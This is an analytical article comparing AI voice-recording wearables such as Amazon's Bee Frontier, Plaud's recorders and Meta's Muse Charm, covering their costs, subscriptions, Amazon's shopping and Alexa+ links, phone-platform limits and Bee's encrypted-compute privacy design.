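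All this uses power. A Bluetooth radio only has to reach a phone a metre or so away, while a 5G radio has to reach a mast that may be more than a kilometre away. A lit screen also uses far more power than a pair of microphones. Meta claims up to 24 hours on a charge for the Charm, while Amazon claims seven days for the Frontier. At the claimed rates, a Charm owner would charge the device 365 times a year, a Frontier owner 52 times and an Eclipse owner about 17 times. Daily charging is easy enough for people who already charge a phone every day. But Meta's figure also doesn't separate standby from active use, and several hours of meeting notes could well drain the battery before the evening.

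The parts also take up space. A device with a 2-inch screen is too big for most people to wear comfortably on a collar, so it goes into a pocket or hangs from a bag, which are poor places to record from. It is also easy to lose. TechSpot notes that Meta sells cases and straps for attaching it to a bag or keys. The device's IP54 rating covers light rain and spills but not being dropped in a sink of water, which the Frontier should survive.

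More important for recording, people take out the Charm when they want to use it. The owner presses the side button, unlocks it with a fingerprint and starts talking. Meta shows it taking notes in a meeting, where it can sit on the table and may do at least as well as a wristband. But it would have been much less likely to record Siegler's exchange with the hotel bartender. The cheaper, simpler Frontier is the better design for recording unplanned conversations, while the Charm is better for asking questions and getting things done.

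### The devices side by side

The table gives manufacturers' claims where they exist. Plaud's figures for recording time and storage are those it advertised at launch. A dash means no figure was confirmed as of December 2026. "App" means the owner reads or asks for results on a phone or computer.

| Device | Form | Battery | Sensors | Storage on device | Phone needed | Can it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
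| Bee Frontier | Wristband or clip | Up to 7 days, listening hours not given | Two microphones | — | Yes | No, app or Echo speaker |
| Bee Eclipse (not yet shipping) | Card on phone | More than 21 days, listening hours not given | Microphones, call method unclear | — | Yes | No, app or Echo speaker |
| Plaud Note and Note Pro | Card on phone | About 30 hours of recording | Microphones and vibration sensor | 64 GB | Not while recording meetings | No, app |
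| Plaud NotePin | Wearable capsule | About 20 hours of recording | Microphones | 64 GB | Not while recording | No, app |
| Pocket | Attaches to phone | — | Microphone and vibration sensor | — | Yes, for calls | No, app |
| Omi | Small wearable | — | Microphone | — | Yes | App |
| Friend | Pendant | — | Microphone | — | Yes | Yes, by text message |
| Muse Charm | Pocket device | Up to 24 hours, mix of use not given | Microphones, two cameras, fingerprint sensor | — | Only for set-up | Yes, by voice and on screen |
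| Stream | Ring | — | Microphone | — | Yes | Yes, through its chatbot |

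## What the devices cost once subscriptions are counted

The Frontier, which has two microphones, one button and no screen, costs $74.99, about a quarter of the $299 that Meta charges for the Muse Charm. An owner who keeps the Bee Pro subscription will have spent $206.88 after one year and $350.76 after two, most of it on the subscription.

*Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices* (Low, 2026) called the devices cheap but added that buyers would need Bee Pro to make the most of them. The cheapest option therefore depends on what the buyer needs. Bee costs the least for someone who wants either short summaries or full transcripts of every day. For someone who wants transcripts of only a few meetings a month, a Plaud card can cost less overall, even at twice the Frontier's price.

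### What Bee's free plan leaves out

Bee Pro costs $11.99 a month and removes the free plan's 14-day limit on memory. It also adds many features, including better AI models for processing audio, according to Shukla (2026) in *Amazon's New Gadgets Include An AI Assistant That's Always Listening To You*.

| Feature | Free plan | Bee Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 14 days | Unlimited |
| Recaps and conversation summaries | Yes | Yes |
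| Transcripts | No | Yes |
| Suggested tasks | No | Yes |
| AI models for processing audio | Standard | Better |
| Daily memories, chat assistant and templates | No | Yes |
| Desktop app | No | Yes |
| Links to email, calendar, photos and health data | No | Yes |
| Links to Alexa+ and Amazon.com | No | Yes |

The free plan doesn't seem to cap listening hours, so its users can apparently leave the Frontier on all day. Their summaries may be worse than those on the paid plan, though Shukla doesn't say how much better the paid models are. Without transcripts to check the summaries against, these users would also find it hard to notice a difference in quality.

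New customers get Bee Pro free for 30 days, so early impressions of a Bee device mostly reflect the paid plan. Siegler called the Frontier "pretty amazing", especially at "a mere $75", and praised its suggested action items. Those suggestions require Bee Pro, and the review appeared well within the trial period, so Siegler was almost certainly praising a service that costs $206.88 in its first year.

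One customer review on Bee's home page says that Bee gives the "MOST BANG FOR YOUR BUCK" of any competitor, and another calls it inexpensive. All the reviews there date from before October 15, 2026, when Amazon introduced Bee Pro, so these customers were presumably using the $49.99 Pioneer without paying a fee.

When the month-long trial ends, owners who don't subscribe move to a free plan that keeps only two weeks of memories. It is unclear whether Bee deletes the older memories or hides them until the owner subscribes. Anyone who plans to stay on the free plan would be safer exporting what they want to keep before day 30.

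### What Pioneer owners keep

Bee tells people who bought a Pioneer before October 15, 2026 that they will keep "the same feature set you have always had, for free". New features, such as the desktop app, require Bee Pro.

This exemption is generous because the Pioneer already did much of what Frontier buyers now pay for, such as connecting to email and calendar. Pioneer buyers pay nothing more for these features, while a Frontier buyer who wants them for two years pays a total of about seven times the Pioneer's price.

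For existing owners, templates are a borderline case between old and new features, since Amazon was still promising them in January 2026. Bee says the exemption applies to people who bought a Pioneer, but doesn't say whether it carries over to a new device. A Pioneer owner with a failing battery should ask about this before buying a Frontier, or they could end up paying $11.99 a month for features they used to get free.

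### Two years of Bee Pro

The total cost of an AI recorder is easy to work out:

total cost = device price + (monthly fee × number of paid months)

Because the first month of Bee Pro is free, the first year has 11 paid months and two years have 23. For the Frontier, that gives:

- one year: $74.99 + ($11.99 × 11) = $206.88
- two years: $74.99 + ($11.99 × 23) = $350.76.

Both totals are $25 higher for the Eclipse, at $231.88 and $375.76. The Eclipse totals are still hypothetical because its sales page offered only an email alert at launch, according to Tech Stories Online's *Bee Frontier AI Wearable and Bee Eclipse Phone Attachment Listed on Amazon* (2026).

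By the seventh payment, a Frontier owner has spent more on the subscription than on the device. Over two years, the subscription makes up 79% of the total cost, which limits how much a holiday sale could help. A 20% discount on a Frontier would save $15, or about five weeks of Bee Pro. Neither Bee device had a confirmed discount as of early December 2026.

Paying by the year saves much more. EconoTimes reports an annual price of $99.99, which is cheaper than paying monthly for anyone who keeps the plan for at least nine paid months. At that price, the Frontier costs $174.98 for the first year and $274.97 for two. Shukla and Rao mention only the monthly price, so buyers should check that the annual one is available.

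Some owners may also have to pay to use Bee through Alexa+. Amazon includes Alexa+ with Prime and charges everyone else $19.99 a month for the full version, which is more than Bee Pro costs. People without Prime can use a free text chat, but it is unclear whether the chat can access Bee's summaries. Few people would pay $19.99 a month just to hear their to-do list, so the Alexa+ option mostly makes Bee a better deal for people who already have Prime.

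### How the rivals compare

Prices for AI recorders change often, and current ones are hard to confirm for many of the devices compared here. The figures below for Plaud, Omi, Friend and Stream are what their makers charged or announced in 2025. They are good enough to show large differences, but are worth checking before choosing between two devices that are $20 apart.

Plaud sold the Note and the NotePin for $159 each and the Note Pro for $179. Its free plan included 300 minutes of transcription a month. A middle plan raised this to 1,200 minutes for $17.99 a month or $99.99 a year, and an unlimited plan cost $29.99 a month or $239.99 a year.

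The table compares costs for two kinds of owner. The light user never pays for a plan and accepts the limits of free use. The heavy user wants unlimited transcription, or the closest plan the maker offers, and pays monthly where possible. For Pocket's Pro plan, the table uses the annual price of about $200 because no monthly price was confirmed.

| Device | Device price | Light user, two years | Heavy user, one year | Heavy user, two years |
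|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier | $74.99 | $74.99 | $206.88 | $350.76 |
| Bee Eclipse (not yet shipping) | $99.99 | $99.99 | $231.88 | $375.76 |
| Plaud Note or NotePin | $159 | $159 | $518.88 | $878.76 |
| Plaud Note Pro | $179 | $179 | $538.88 | $898.76 |
| Pocket | — | — | About $200 plus device | About $400 plus device |
| Omi | $89 | $89 | — | — |
| Friend | $129 | $129 | No transcription plan | No transcription plan |
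| Muse Charm | $299 | $299 plus any 5G fee in year two | $299 | $299 plus 5G fee in year two |
| Stream | $249 | $249 | $369, wearer's notes only | $489, wearer's notes only |

For light users, the devices rank in order of hardware price. The Frontier is the cheapest at $74.99, Omi costs $14 more, and the Charm is the most expensive.

For heavy users, the Frontier remains the cheapest, but the order of the others changes. Plaud's cards go from mid-priced to the most expensive, at more than twice the cost of a Frontier with Bee Pro over two years. The Charm, for which launch coverage lists no transcription fee, drops from the most expensive to one of the cheapest. Pocket's subscription alone costs more over two years than a Frontier and Bee Pro together.

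Monthly billing makes Plaud look somewhat worse than it is, because paying annually for its unlimited plan saves about $120 a year. With annual billing, a Plaud Note costs $638.98 over two years and a Frontier costs $274.97. For the Note to match the Frontier, Plaud would have to cut its unlimited plan from about $240 a year to $58, so the Frontier should remain cheaper for heavy users after any ordinary change in Plaud's prices.

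Prices are closer in the middle of the market. Plaud's 1,200-minute plan and Bee Pro both cost $99.99 a year, so a customer who records up to 20 hours a month pays the same subscription for either. The Frontier is cheaper only because the device costs $84 less. That difference is fairly small over two years, and someone who wants to replay the audio could reasonably pay it for a Plaud.

Plaud is cheaper for anyone who needs transcripts of less than 300 minutes of recordings a month. Its free plan includes them, so the total stays at $159. The Frontier's free plan doesn't, so its owner needs Bee Pro, and on monthly billing the total passes $159 with the eighth payment. After two years, the Plaud owner has spent $191.76 less. A freelancer who has one hour-long client meeting a week would record about 260 minutes a month, which is about 40 minutes under Plaud's free limit.

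Friend, Omi and Stream are harder to rank by price because they do different things. Friend charged no subscription, but its flat $129 price is good value only for someone who wants a companion that sends messages. Omi's software is open-source, so a technically skilled owner could run parts of it themselves and pay an AI company directly for the processing. Stream's $10 monthly plan covers notes and chats that the wearer speaks into the ring, which can't record other people's meetings on any plan.

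### The price Meta hasn't set

The Charm's price includes 12 months of 5G service from the US carrier Verizon. After that, Meta's terms require a paid plan to keep the connection, but Meta hasn't published a price for it (Park, 2026, *Meta Muse Charm*). Owners get the full 12 months from the day they first activate the device, provided they do so by the end of 2027.

If the fee turns out to be *p* dollars a month, a Charm will cost $299 + 12*p* over two years. That is less than a Frontier with monthly Bee Pro only if *p* is below $4.31. American phone companies have often charged about $10 a month to connect a smartwatch. At that rate, the Charm would cost $419 over two years, about $68 more than the Frontier. With Bee's annual plan, the Frontier is cheaper even if Meta charges no monthly fee.

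Park notes that Meta hasn't explained what will still work without a cellular plan, so it's unclear whether owners can avoid the fee by using Wi-Fi or connecting through a phone. The omission is awkward because the device's main selling point is that it works away from a phone. The included service may also slow down once the owner has used a certain amount of data in a month.

The $299 Charm is a different kind of product, since it can order food or book a haircut. But people with a smartwatch may already be able to do most of what it does through Muse's app, without spending anything more. Park cites a summary of a review by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, who spent a week with the Charm and found that it added little to the app.

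### Which customers end up paying

Companies limit their free plans in different ways, and each way pushes a different kind of customer to subscribe.

Plaud's limit on minutes affects people who record a lot. Rao and the other launch reports describe no such limit for Bee, which makes sense for a device that Amazon wants people to wear all day. Korshakov's estimate of 137 minutes of speech a day comes to about 4,100 minutes a month. Someone who recorded that much would use up Plaud's free plan on the third day of each month and its 1,200-minute plan on the ninth.

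A limit on history, like Bee's, affects people who go back to old conversations. A patient who sees a specialist every three months, for example, might want to remember what the doctor advised last time. A half-hour appointment would fit easily within a 300-minute limit, but Bee's free plan would drop the summary about eleven weeks before the next visit. Despite hardly using the device, the patient would have to pay for Bee Pro or copy the summary somewhere else each time.

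Pocket's free plan also limits how long material stays available. Customers considering such a plan have reason to check whether transcripts disappear along with summaries, since software can write a new summary from a saved transcript. If the transcript is gone and the maker has deleted the audio, as Bee does, no new summary can be made.

A student with three one-hour lectures a week would record about 780 minutes a month, well over Plaud's free allowance. On Bee's free plan, the same student could record every lecture but would have only the last two weeks of summaries when revising for an exam.

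Bee's free plan also limits what the software can do with a conversation. The 14-day limit doesn't affect the friends from the café, because Thursday's dinner is over by then, but the wearer doesn't get the suggested reminder or the calendar invitation, the features Amazon mostly advertises. Someone who buys a Frontier for the reminders will also have to pay $11.99 a month.

### Whether Amazon sells Bee near cost

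Amazon has a history of selling devices cheaply and hoping to earn money from them later. At a launch of Kindle tablets in 2012, Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, said the company wanted to make money when people used its devices rather than when they bought them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. It also reported that teams inside the company justified products partly by "downstream impact", an estimate of how much customers later spent elsewhere at Amazon.

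There is little evidence on whether the Frontier follows the same pattern. Amazon hasn't published what the Frontier costs to make or whether Bee earns a profit. It also doesn't report the devices business separately in its accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the losses have shrunk since 2021. Siegler's enthusiasm about the price shows that the Frontier seems cheap to a buyer, but it doesn't show how the price compares with the cost of the parts.

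My best guess is that Amazon makes a modest profit on each Frontier, before counting design, returns and the cost of running the service. The device has no screen, camera or cellular radio, which are among the expensive parts of a portable device. Amazon sells it through its own store, so it doesn't have to share the $74.99 with another retailer. The price is also 50% higher than the Pioneer's, even though Bee, as a small start-up, presumably paid more for parts than Amazon does.

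For a customer who records 137 minutes of speech a day, Bee has to transcribe about 830 hours a year. In 2025, speech recognition companies charged developers roughly 4 to 36 cents per hour of audio, or $33 to $300 a year for that much speech. Amazon runs its own servers, so its costs are probably near the low end of that range or below it. Even at $33 a year, transcription for such a customer on the free plan would cost as much as the Frontier's full price in a little over two years, before counting the cost of the hardware.

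A Bee Pro subscription brings in $99.99 to $143.88 a year, which would comfortably cover that lower estimate. This fits the one direct statement about Bee's finances, reported by EconoTimes, in which Bee says subscription revenue helps pay for the AI services behind the paid features. It also fits the decision to reserve the better AI models for subscribers.

Amazon includes its shopping link, which lets Bee suggest products the owner has mentioned, only in Bee Pro. This is further evidence that Amazon wants subscriptions, since a company relying mainly on later purchases would want as many customers as possible to turn the link on. Amazon may still hope for extra sales from subscribers, but it has given up the chance to earn them from free users.

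The device's price probably covers roughly what it costs Amazon, while subscribers pay for the AI, including some of what free users consume. If most owners let the trial lapse, Amazon could have a reason to shorten the 14 days or cap the hours of listening. Bee's promise to Pioneer owners doesn't cover people who buy a Frontier today.

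## What Bee gains and loses from its ties to Amazon

Bee Pro subscribers can ask Alexa+ about their conversations and let Amazon.com suggest products they have mentioned, which Bee could hardly have built as a start-up. Both features are small conveniences so far, and the second reminds customers that Bee's owner is also a retailer. Neither makes up for Amazon's lack of its own phone, which leaves Bee working within limits that Apple and Google set.

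### Asking an Echo about a conversation

Suppose the wearer from the café is cooking on Wednesday evening and can't remember what time Thursday's dinner is. They can ask the kitchen Echo speaker "What are my Bee to-dos?", one of Bee's sample questions, and hear the answer without washing their hands. Amazon also suggests asking for a meeting summary or the name of a book a friend recommended.

Setting this up requires Bee Pro, Alexa+ and a personal Amazon account. Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* excludes business accounts, so anyone with an Echo on an office account would have to reset it and start again with a personal account.

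Owners then have to link the two services. Amazon's announcement doesn't give the steps, but the general method in Amazon's *Connect Your Third-Party Services to Alexa+* probably applies to Bee. Owners open the Alexa app, choose "More" and then "Explore Alexa+ Services", pick a service and follow the linking process. They can unlink it in the same place.

Judging by how voice assistants usually work, the question about Thursday then goes through three steps:

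1. The Echo sends the spoken question to Amazon's servers, where Alexa+ recognizes it as a question about Bee.
2. Alexa+ requests the to-dos from Bee, and Bee sends them back as text.
3. Alexa+ turns the text into speech, and the Echo plays it.

Alexa+ must therefore be able to read at least the part of Bee's memory that it speaks aloud. Bee promises that not even Amazon can access an owner's data "unless you choose to share it", and linking Alexa+ presumably counts as choosing to. Amazon hasn't explained how much the owner then shares. Bee could search its own memory for the book and send only the title, or it could give Alexa+ many summaries to search.

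Alexa+ may also remember what it reads out. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, Alexa remembers conversations across Echo devices, Fire TV, the Alexa app and Amazon's store. That help page isn't about Bee, but if Amazon treats Bee's answers like any other Alexa conversation, details from Bee could still reach the shopping assistant when an owner links only Alexa+. Cautious owners may want to leave both links off until Amazon clarifies this.

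### Turning a remark into a product suggestion

The Amazon.com link turns remarks such as "we're out of dish soap" into product suggestions. The owner needs Bee Pro and has to opt in, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's new AI devices can listen to conversations and suggest things to buy*. Bee's software then picks out the soap while processing the conversation, and some version of the remark goes to Amazon's store. The store finds matching products, and the suggestions appear on the Amazon homepage and in Bee's phone and desktop apps. The owner still has to click on one and pay, since Amazon hasn't announced any automatic purchases through Bee.

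Amazon's announcement doesn't list the data that passes to the store. The store would need at least the words "dish soap" and the identity of the owner's account. Better suggestions would require more data, some of it much more sensitive, such as the fact that a child has eczema and needs unscented soap.

Amazon also describes Bee's product suggestions more narrowly than Bee does. Amazon writes that Bee can bring up items the owner mentions, while Bee's home page describes using "insights from your life" to suggest items the owner "might need". Under Bee's description, an owner who complains of a sore back could get a suggestion for a heating pad. Amazon's description wouldn't cover that remark because it doesn't mention a product.

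Showing suggestions on the homepage could cause trouble for people who share an Amazon account. If someone tells a friend that they plan to buy their partner a watch, the partner might see watches the next time they open the store.

Amazon's general privacy notice presumably applies once a product interest reaches the store. In it, Amazon says it is "not in the business of selling our customers' personal information" to others, but this does not rule out using the information to sell things to those customers. It is unclear whether turning off the link erases the interests Amazon has already received.

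### Selling through Amazon's own store

Amazon put the Frontier in its store on the day of the announcement, and Siegler bought one "almost on a whim" because it cost $75. A huge store is good at prompting impulse purchases like that. But Siegler had been following Bee since before Amazon bought it, so his purchase is weak evidence of how shoppers who have never heard of Bee would behave.

There isn't much other evidence. Amazon hasn't published sales figures for any Bee device, so nobody outside the company can compare sales before and after the takeover. Plaud also sells its recorders on Amazon, so being sold there is no advantage in itself. To give Bee an advantage, Amazon would have to promote it more heavily than its rivals, for instance on the homepage or during big sales events.

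Amazon seems to have held back from promoting Bee so far. Siegler thought the launch had less fanfare than the product deserved, possibly because Amazon feared a public backlash against a device that listens to everyone. The company may also have legal reasons for restraint. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, partly for allegedly favouring its own products in search results.

Amazon runs stores in more than 20 countries, but the Frontier is clearly on sale only in the United States, so Bee isn't yet using most of those stores.

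### What 600 million Alexa devices are worth to Bee

In January 2026, GeekWire reported more than 600 million Alexa-enabled devices and, by Amazon's count, tens of millions of Alexa+ users. Both figures are nearly a year old, and the number of Alexa+ users has probably grown, because the service was still in early access at the time.

The smaller figure matters more to Bee, since an Echo owner without Alexa+ can't use the link. The larger one also counts every speaker in homes that have several, and it covers the whole world. If 30 million people had Alexa+ and, purely as an illustration, 1% of them bought a Frontier, Amazon would sell 300,000, which would be a lot for an AI recorder. Amazon hasn't published how many Alexa+ customers own a Bee device, or how many Bee owners have linked the two.

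Owning an Echo also probably does not make people want an AI recorder. The Echo gives Bee a speaker, which the Frontier lacks, but the owner's phone can already show the same to-do list. The link helps most when the owner's hands are busy, such as in a kitchen or a car. In its preview of CES 2026, Amazon (2026) announced Alexa+ for Samsung televisions and related voice technology for some BMW cars, but did not say whether Bee would work with either.

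Rivals may be able to get a similar link. The same preview includes an Alexa+ connection for Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, that lets customers track their health information through Alexa. Plaud or Pocket could ask for a connection too, and Amazon has some reason to agree, because Alexa+ is more useful when it works with more services. Bee's main advantage would then be that Amazon is unlikely to cut off its own product.

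### Whether suggestions lead to extra purchases

Amazon already runs the shop, holds its customers' payment details and delivers the goods. According to Sacra's investor analysis *Amazon's integration threatens Instinct*, this lets Bee complete an owner's intended purchase faster than an independent AI agent could.

Amazon also knows what its customers have bought. It suggests that they ask Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in its store, questions such as "When did I last order AA batteries?" If Bee passed on a remark about flat batteries, the store could offer the same brand and size as last time. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), the assistant can also add items to a cart for the customer to review, or buy a product automatically once its price falls to a target. Amazon could connect these tools to Bee, but hasn't announced that it will.

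All of this gives reason to expect extra purchases, but there is little evidence of them. Amazon reported in January that Alexa+ customers made three times more purchases, apparently compared with users of the older Alexa, but it gave no baseline figure. A customer who went from one voice purchase a year to three would fit the claim, and might previously have ordered the other two on a phone. The baseline was probably low, since the business magazine SUCCESS reports that most Echo owners didn't shop by voice, though Amazon had expected them to.

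Bee's suggestions may do better than voice shopping did because they appear with pictures and prices on a page where people already shop, but the commissions look small. Amazon charges outside sellers about 15% in many categories, or 75 cents on a $5 bottle of dish soap, and someone who has run out of soap would have bought some anyway. To match the $99.99 it gets from an annual Bee Pro subscription, Amazon would need commissions on about $667 a year in purchases that the owner wouldn't otherwise have made there, and few people forget to buy that much.

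Advertising could bring in more. Brands already pay Amazon for prominent places in its store, and a conversation about running shoes would be a good moment to advertise a pair. Amazon's announcement doesn't cover whether brands can pay to appear among Bee's suggestions, which a customer would reasonably want to know before opting in.

### When a reminder looks like an advertisement

In TechRadar's *Amazon's new Bee AI device can turn every conversation into a shopping opportunity*, published five days after the launch, columnist Eric Hal Schwartz imagines a Bee owner mentioning a sore back, a strange noise from the car and a child's new interest in dinosaurs. Schwartz would be happy with reminders to see a doctor, take the car in and buy museum tickets. But a retailer can also learn from the same remarks about possible purchases it might otherwise never have heard of.

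Bee's ties to Amazon create a conflict of interest. As a retailer, Amazon has a reason to suggest products whether or not Bee's users need them. A user can't easily tell whether the software suggested a product because it was useful or because it was profitable.

Amazon's answer is that the link stays off unless the owner opts in. This works well for owners, who can decline the link and keep the summaries and reminders, but it does less for a friend in the conversation, who has no say in the setting. Schwartz acknowledges that the link is opt-in and that Amazon hasn't said it will turn every overheard complaint into a recommendation, but the column's objection is partly that Amazon wanted the feature at all.

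The shopping feature has already affected how people hear about Bee. GeekWire and TechRadar mentioned shopping in their headlines, as did SiliconANGLE's launch report, *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices* (Dotson, 2026). Only GeekWire's headline made clear that owners have to opt in, so a reader who saw only the other two could easily assume that the suggestions were on by default.

Some of the suspicion would exist without the link. Soon after Amazon bought Bee in 2025, TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* was already warning that conversations could be used to recommend products. People also remember how Amazon handled Alexa recordings. BGR points out that human reviewers listened to some of them to improve the service, and that Amazon added an opt-out only after a backlash.

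In a September 2025 privacy notice quoted by BGR, Bee disclosed that it had "shared" limited data with outside advertisers over the previous year but had not sold any. BGR doesn't report that the data included conversations, and companies often use "shared" to describe ordinary tracking of website visitors.

Amazon might be better off without the shopping link, since it probably earns little and makes the whole product harder to trust. The Alexa+ link is more useful and has attracted much less criticism.

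### What Apple and Google control

Amazon stopped selling its only smartphone, the Fire Phone, in 2015, about a year after launching it. The Frontier therefore seems to reach the internet through another company's phone, and Apple or Google decides what Bee's app can do there. This limits many of Bee's functions:

- Continuous capture depends on the app working while the phone is in a pocket. Both iPhones and Android phones pause background apps to save power. If an owner swipes the Bee app closed on an iPhone, the phone generally won't reopen it when the wristband has something to send, and the owner may not notice until a conversation is missing.
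- Apple and Google largely stop ordinary apps from recording phone calls, so the Eclipse may have to pick up calls through vibration.
- iPhone apps can't read the owner's text messages. If the friend from the café sends a text to move Thursday's dinner to eight, Bee won't know, though Apple's own software could.
- Bee gets health data from Apple's HealthKit, and Amazon doesn't name an equivalent for Android. Apple forbids apps to use this data for advertising, so Bee can't use a run of bad nights to suggest a mattress.
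- Google decides which outside apps can read Gmail and Google Calendar, and on what terms. Its own assistant, Gemini, doesn't need another company's permission.
- Apple's limits on watch software kept Bee's Apple Watch app from doing everything the Pioneer did.

Apple and Google are unlikely to ban Bee outright, since both already carry apps from direct competitors and regulators are watching them. In March 2025 the European Commission ordered Apple to open several iPhone features, including some background activity, to other companies' devices, but that doesn't help Frontier owners in the United States. More likely, Bee will always be slightly worse at some tasks than software built into the phone.

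Bee's smaller rivals mostly face the same limits, but Plaud copes with them better because its recorders store audio. If the app is paused, Plaud's transfer to the phone is only delayed, whereas a Frontier owner could lose the conversation.

Amazon may be looking for a way to reduce Bee's dependence on phones. In January 2026 Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, hinted to GeekWire at new "personal mobile devices" that would let customers take Alexa+ with them through the day. He may have meant the new Bee devices, or a device with its own mobile connection, which would depend less on phones but need a larger battery, as the Muse Charm does.

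### How the large platforms are approaching the same idea

Siegler was unsure whether every large technology and AI company would quickly copy Bee or a backlash would get such devices banned. A wristband with two microphones and a button isn't hard to copy, so the most serious competitors are companies that already offer a popular assistant, a phone, or both.

| Company | Product or feature | Status in December 2026 | Makes its own phone? |
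|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Charm, a pocket device for the Muse agent | Shipping | No |
| Meta | Technology and staff from Limitless, maker of a recording pendant | Purchase announced in 2025, no successor to the pendant confirmed | No |
| OpenAI | AI device designed with Jony Ive | Announced, not shipping | No |
| Apple | Siri Recap and Live Rewind on the Apple Watch | Announced, general release not confirmed | Yes |
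| Apple | AirPods with cameras | Reported | Yes |
| Apple | Call recording with transcripts on the iPhone | Shipping | Yes |
| Google | Recorder and Call Notes on Pixel phones | Shipping | Yes |
| Samsung | Transcripts and summaries on Galaxy phones | Shipping | Yes |

Meta wants Muse to carry out tasks as well as remember them. Meta's product page shows the Charm reporting a price drop and offering to book a cheaper flight to Rome. The company also advertises that Muse can research, track prices and handle scheduling in the background. Bee can draft an email or a calendar invitation, but Amazon hasn't shown it booking anything. Customers who distrust Amazon's motives may also distrust Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising.

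Meta also bought Limitless, which Siegler had considered perhaps the most promising company making simple AI wearables. Limitless's pendant recorded conversations throughout the day, much as Bee does. The purchase gave Meta people who had worked on continuous recording, but it is unclear how much of their work went into the Charm, which users take out and press when needed. If Meta made a cheap, simple wristband for Muse, it would compete with the Frontier far more directly than the Charm does.

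OpenAI has said less about its plans. It bought a hardware start-up co-founded by Ive, Apple's former design chief, but had not yet released the device when Siegler wrote in late October. Siegler expected it to do more than listen. OpenAI would start with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, which is probably a bigger advantage than a large number of Echo speakers if those users want to ask about their own conversations. It would still face Apple's and Google's limits wherever its device relied on a phone.

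Apple is the biggest threat to the Frontier. Its customers already wear the Apple Watch, and Apple decides what the watch can do with the phone. On October 25, Siegler described the watch feature as still to come, so owners of the newest watches may not have it yet. Apple also risks the same backlash as other companies. According to Siegler, Apple has drawn complaints about products and features of this kind before they reached customers, and one nickname in circulation is "PervPods".

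Google and Samsung are a greater threat to the Eclipse. Google's Recorder app transcribes speech on Pixel phones and summarizes it on some models, and Call Notes does something similar for phone calls. Samsung's Galaxy phones can transcribe and summarize recordings, including calls in some countries. iPhones can save a transcript of a recorded call, and newer models can summarize it. Someone with a recent Pixel who mainly wants notes from calls has little reason to buy a $99.99 card and subscribe to Bee Pro.

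The Frontier faces less competition from these phone features because people have to start most of them for a particular meeting or call. Phone makers have largely covered planned recordings, but Bee still has an opening with unplanned conversations, such as those at a hotel bar or café, at least until Apple's watch feature is widely available.

### What independent makers can offer instead

Plaud, Pocket, Omi, Friend and Sandbar have neither an online superstore nor an assistant in millions of homes, which appeals to some customers. Plaud earns money from recorders and subscriptions, so it has less reason than Amazon to care what its customers buy afterwards. That removes one obvious motive for misusing their data, though it doesn't prove that Plaud handles the data more carefully.

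A small maker's independence can also end quickly, so customers who choose one for its neutrality are relying on its owners not to sell. Bee and Limitless were both independent start-ups until Amazon bought Bee and Meta bought Limitless.

Bee's owners can export their text and connect it to assistants such as Claude, so buying an Amazon device doesn't confine them to Alexa+. This weakens data export as a selling point for Bee's rivals, but Plaud still has an advantage because its customers can export audio as well as text.

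Omi's open-source software offers more independence than either. A programmer can check what the published code does with a conversation, or send the data to a different server. If Omi's maker closed or changed its terms, other people could maintain the software. Most customers can't do these things themselves and would have to rely on volunteers, so the open code mainly benefits technical users and organizations with their own programmers.

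A recorder maker's neutrality matters most to people who do business with Amazon. For example, a company that sells kitchenware through Amazon's store may compete with Amazon's own brands. Its managers may not want an Amazon microphone in the room when they discuss prices, however good the encryption is, and would probably be more comfortable with a Plaud recorder.

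## Whether Amazon can read the conversations

Bee promises on its home page, "Not even Amazon can access your data unless you choose to share it." A seller who keeps a Bee out of a meeting about prices is assuming that Amazon could read what people said there despite this promise.

Owners who link no other service have good reason to believe that ordinary Amazon employees can't read their conversations, because Bee has put several strong barriers in place. But the design doesn't make access impossible, and outsiders can't yet check the most important barriers. The privacy promise covers much less for owners who link Alexa+ or Amazon.com.

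The promise is also broader than it was in January 2026, when Amazon wrote that neither it nor Bee could access transcripts unless customers shared them. The current wording, "your data", should also cover summaries, facts, photos and places.

### What has to be true for the promise to hold

Bee stores conversations in encrypted form, so reading them takes a key. For Amazon to be unable to read them, all of the following have to be true:

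- The owner's phone gives the key only to servers that run approved software.
- The approved software doesn't leak the key or the conversations.
- The server's hardware reports honestly which software is running.
- Nobody at Amazon can swap in different software unnoticed.
- The owner hasn't linked a service that needs readable text.

Bee Private Compute, the encrypted cloud system in which Bee processes its customers' data, is designed to handle the first four. Korshakov described the design in a 2026 conference talk, about eight months after the purchase. As a start-up, Bee had rented servers from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and could rely on AWS's guarantee that it can't see its customers' data. Once Bee's staff worked for Amazon, that guarantee was no longer enough, and Bee had to add protection against people inside the company.

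### How the phone checks a server

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) explains that confidential computing aims to protect data during that work too, using a protected area built into the hardware. The technique is well established, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists versions from IBM, Arm, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

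Before the phone releases the key, it checks that the server is running the software it is supposed to run. This check is known as attestation. Korshakov left the exact protocol out of the talk as too complicated, but attestation generally works like this:

1. When a server starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The fingerprint is a short code that comes out completely different if anyone changes even one character of the software.
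2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the server's software can't copy.
3. The phone checks the signature, which shows that the fingerprint came from genuine hardware.
4. The phone looks for the same fingerprint in a list of approved software.
5. If it finds a match, it sends the owner's key to the server over an encrypted connection.

Bee keeps its list in Sigstore, a log that anyone can inspect. 1Password, a password manager company that uses Sigstore for a similar system, says the log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. Software combines the fingerprints of all the entries, pair by pair, into a single code. Changing an old entry would change that code, and anyone who had saved the earlier code could notice.

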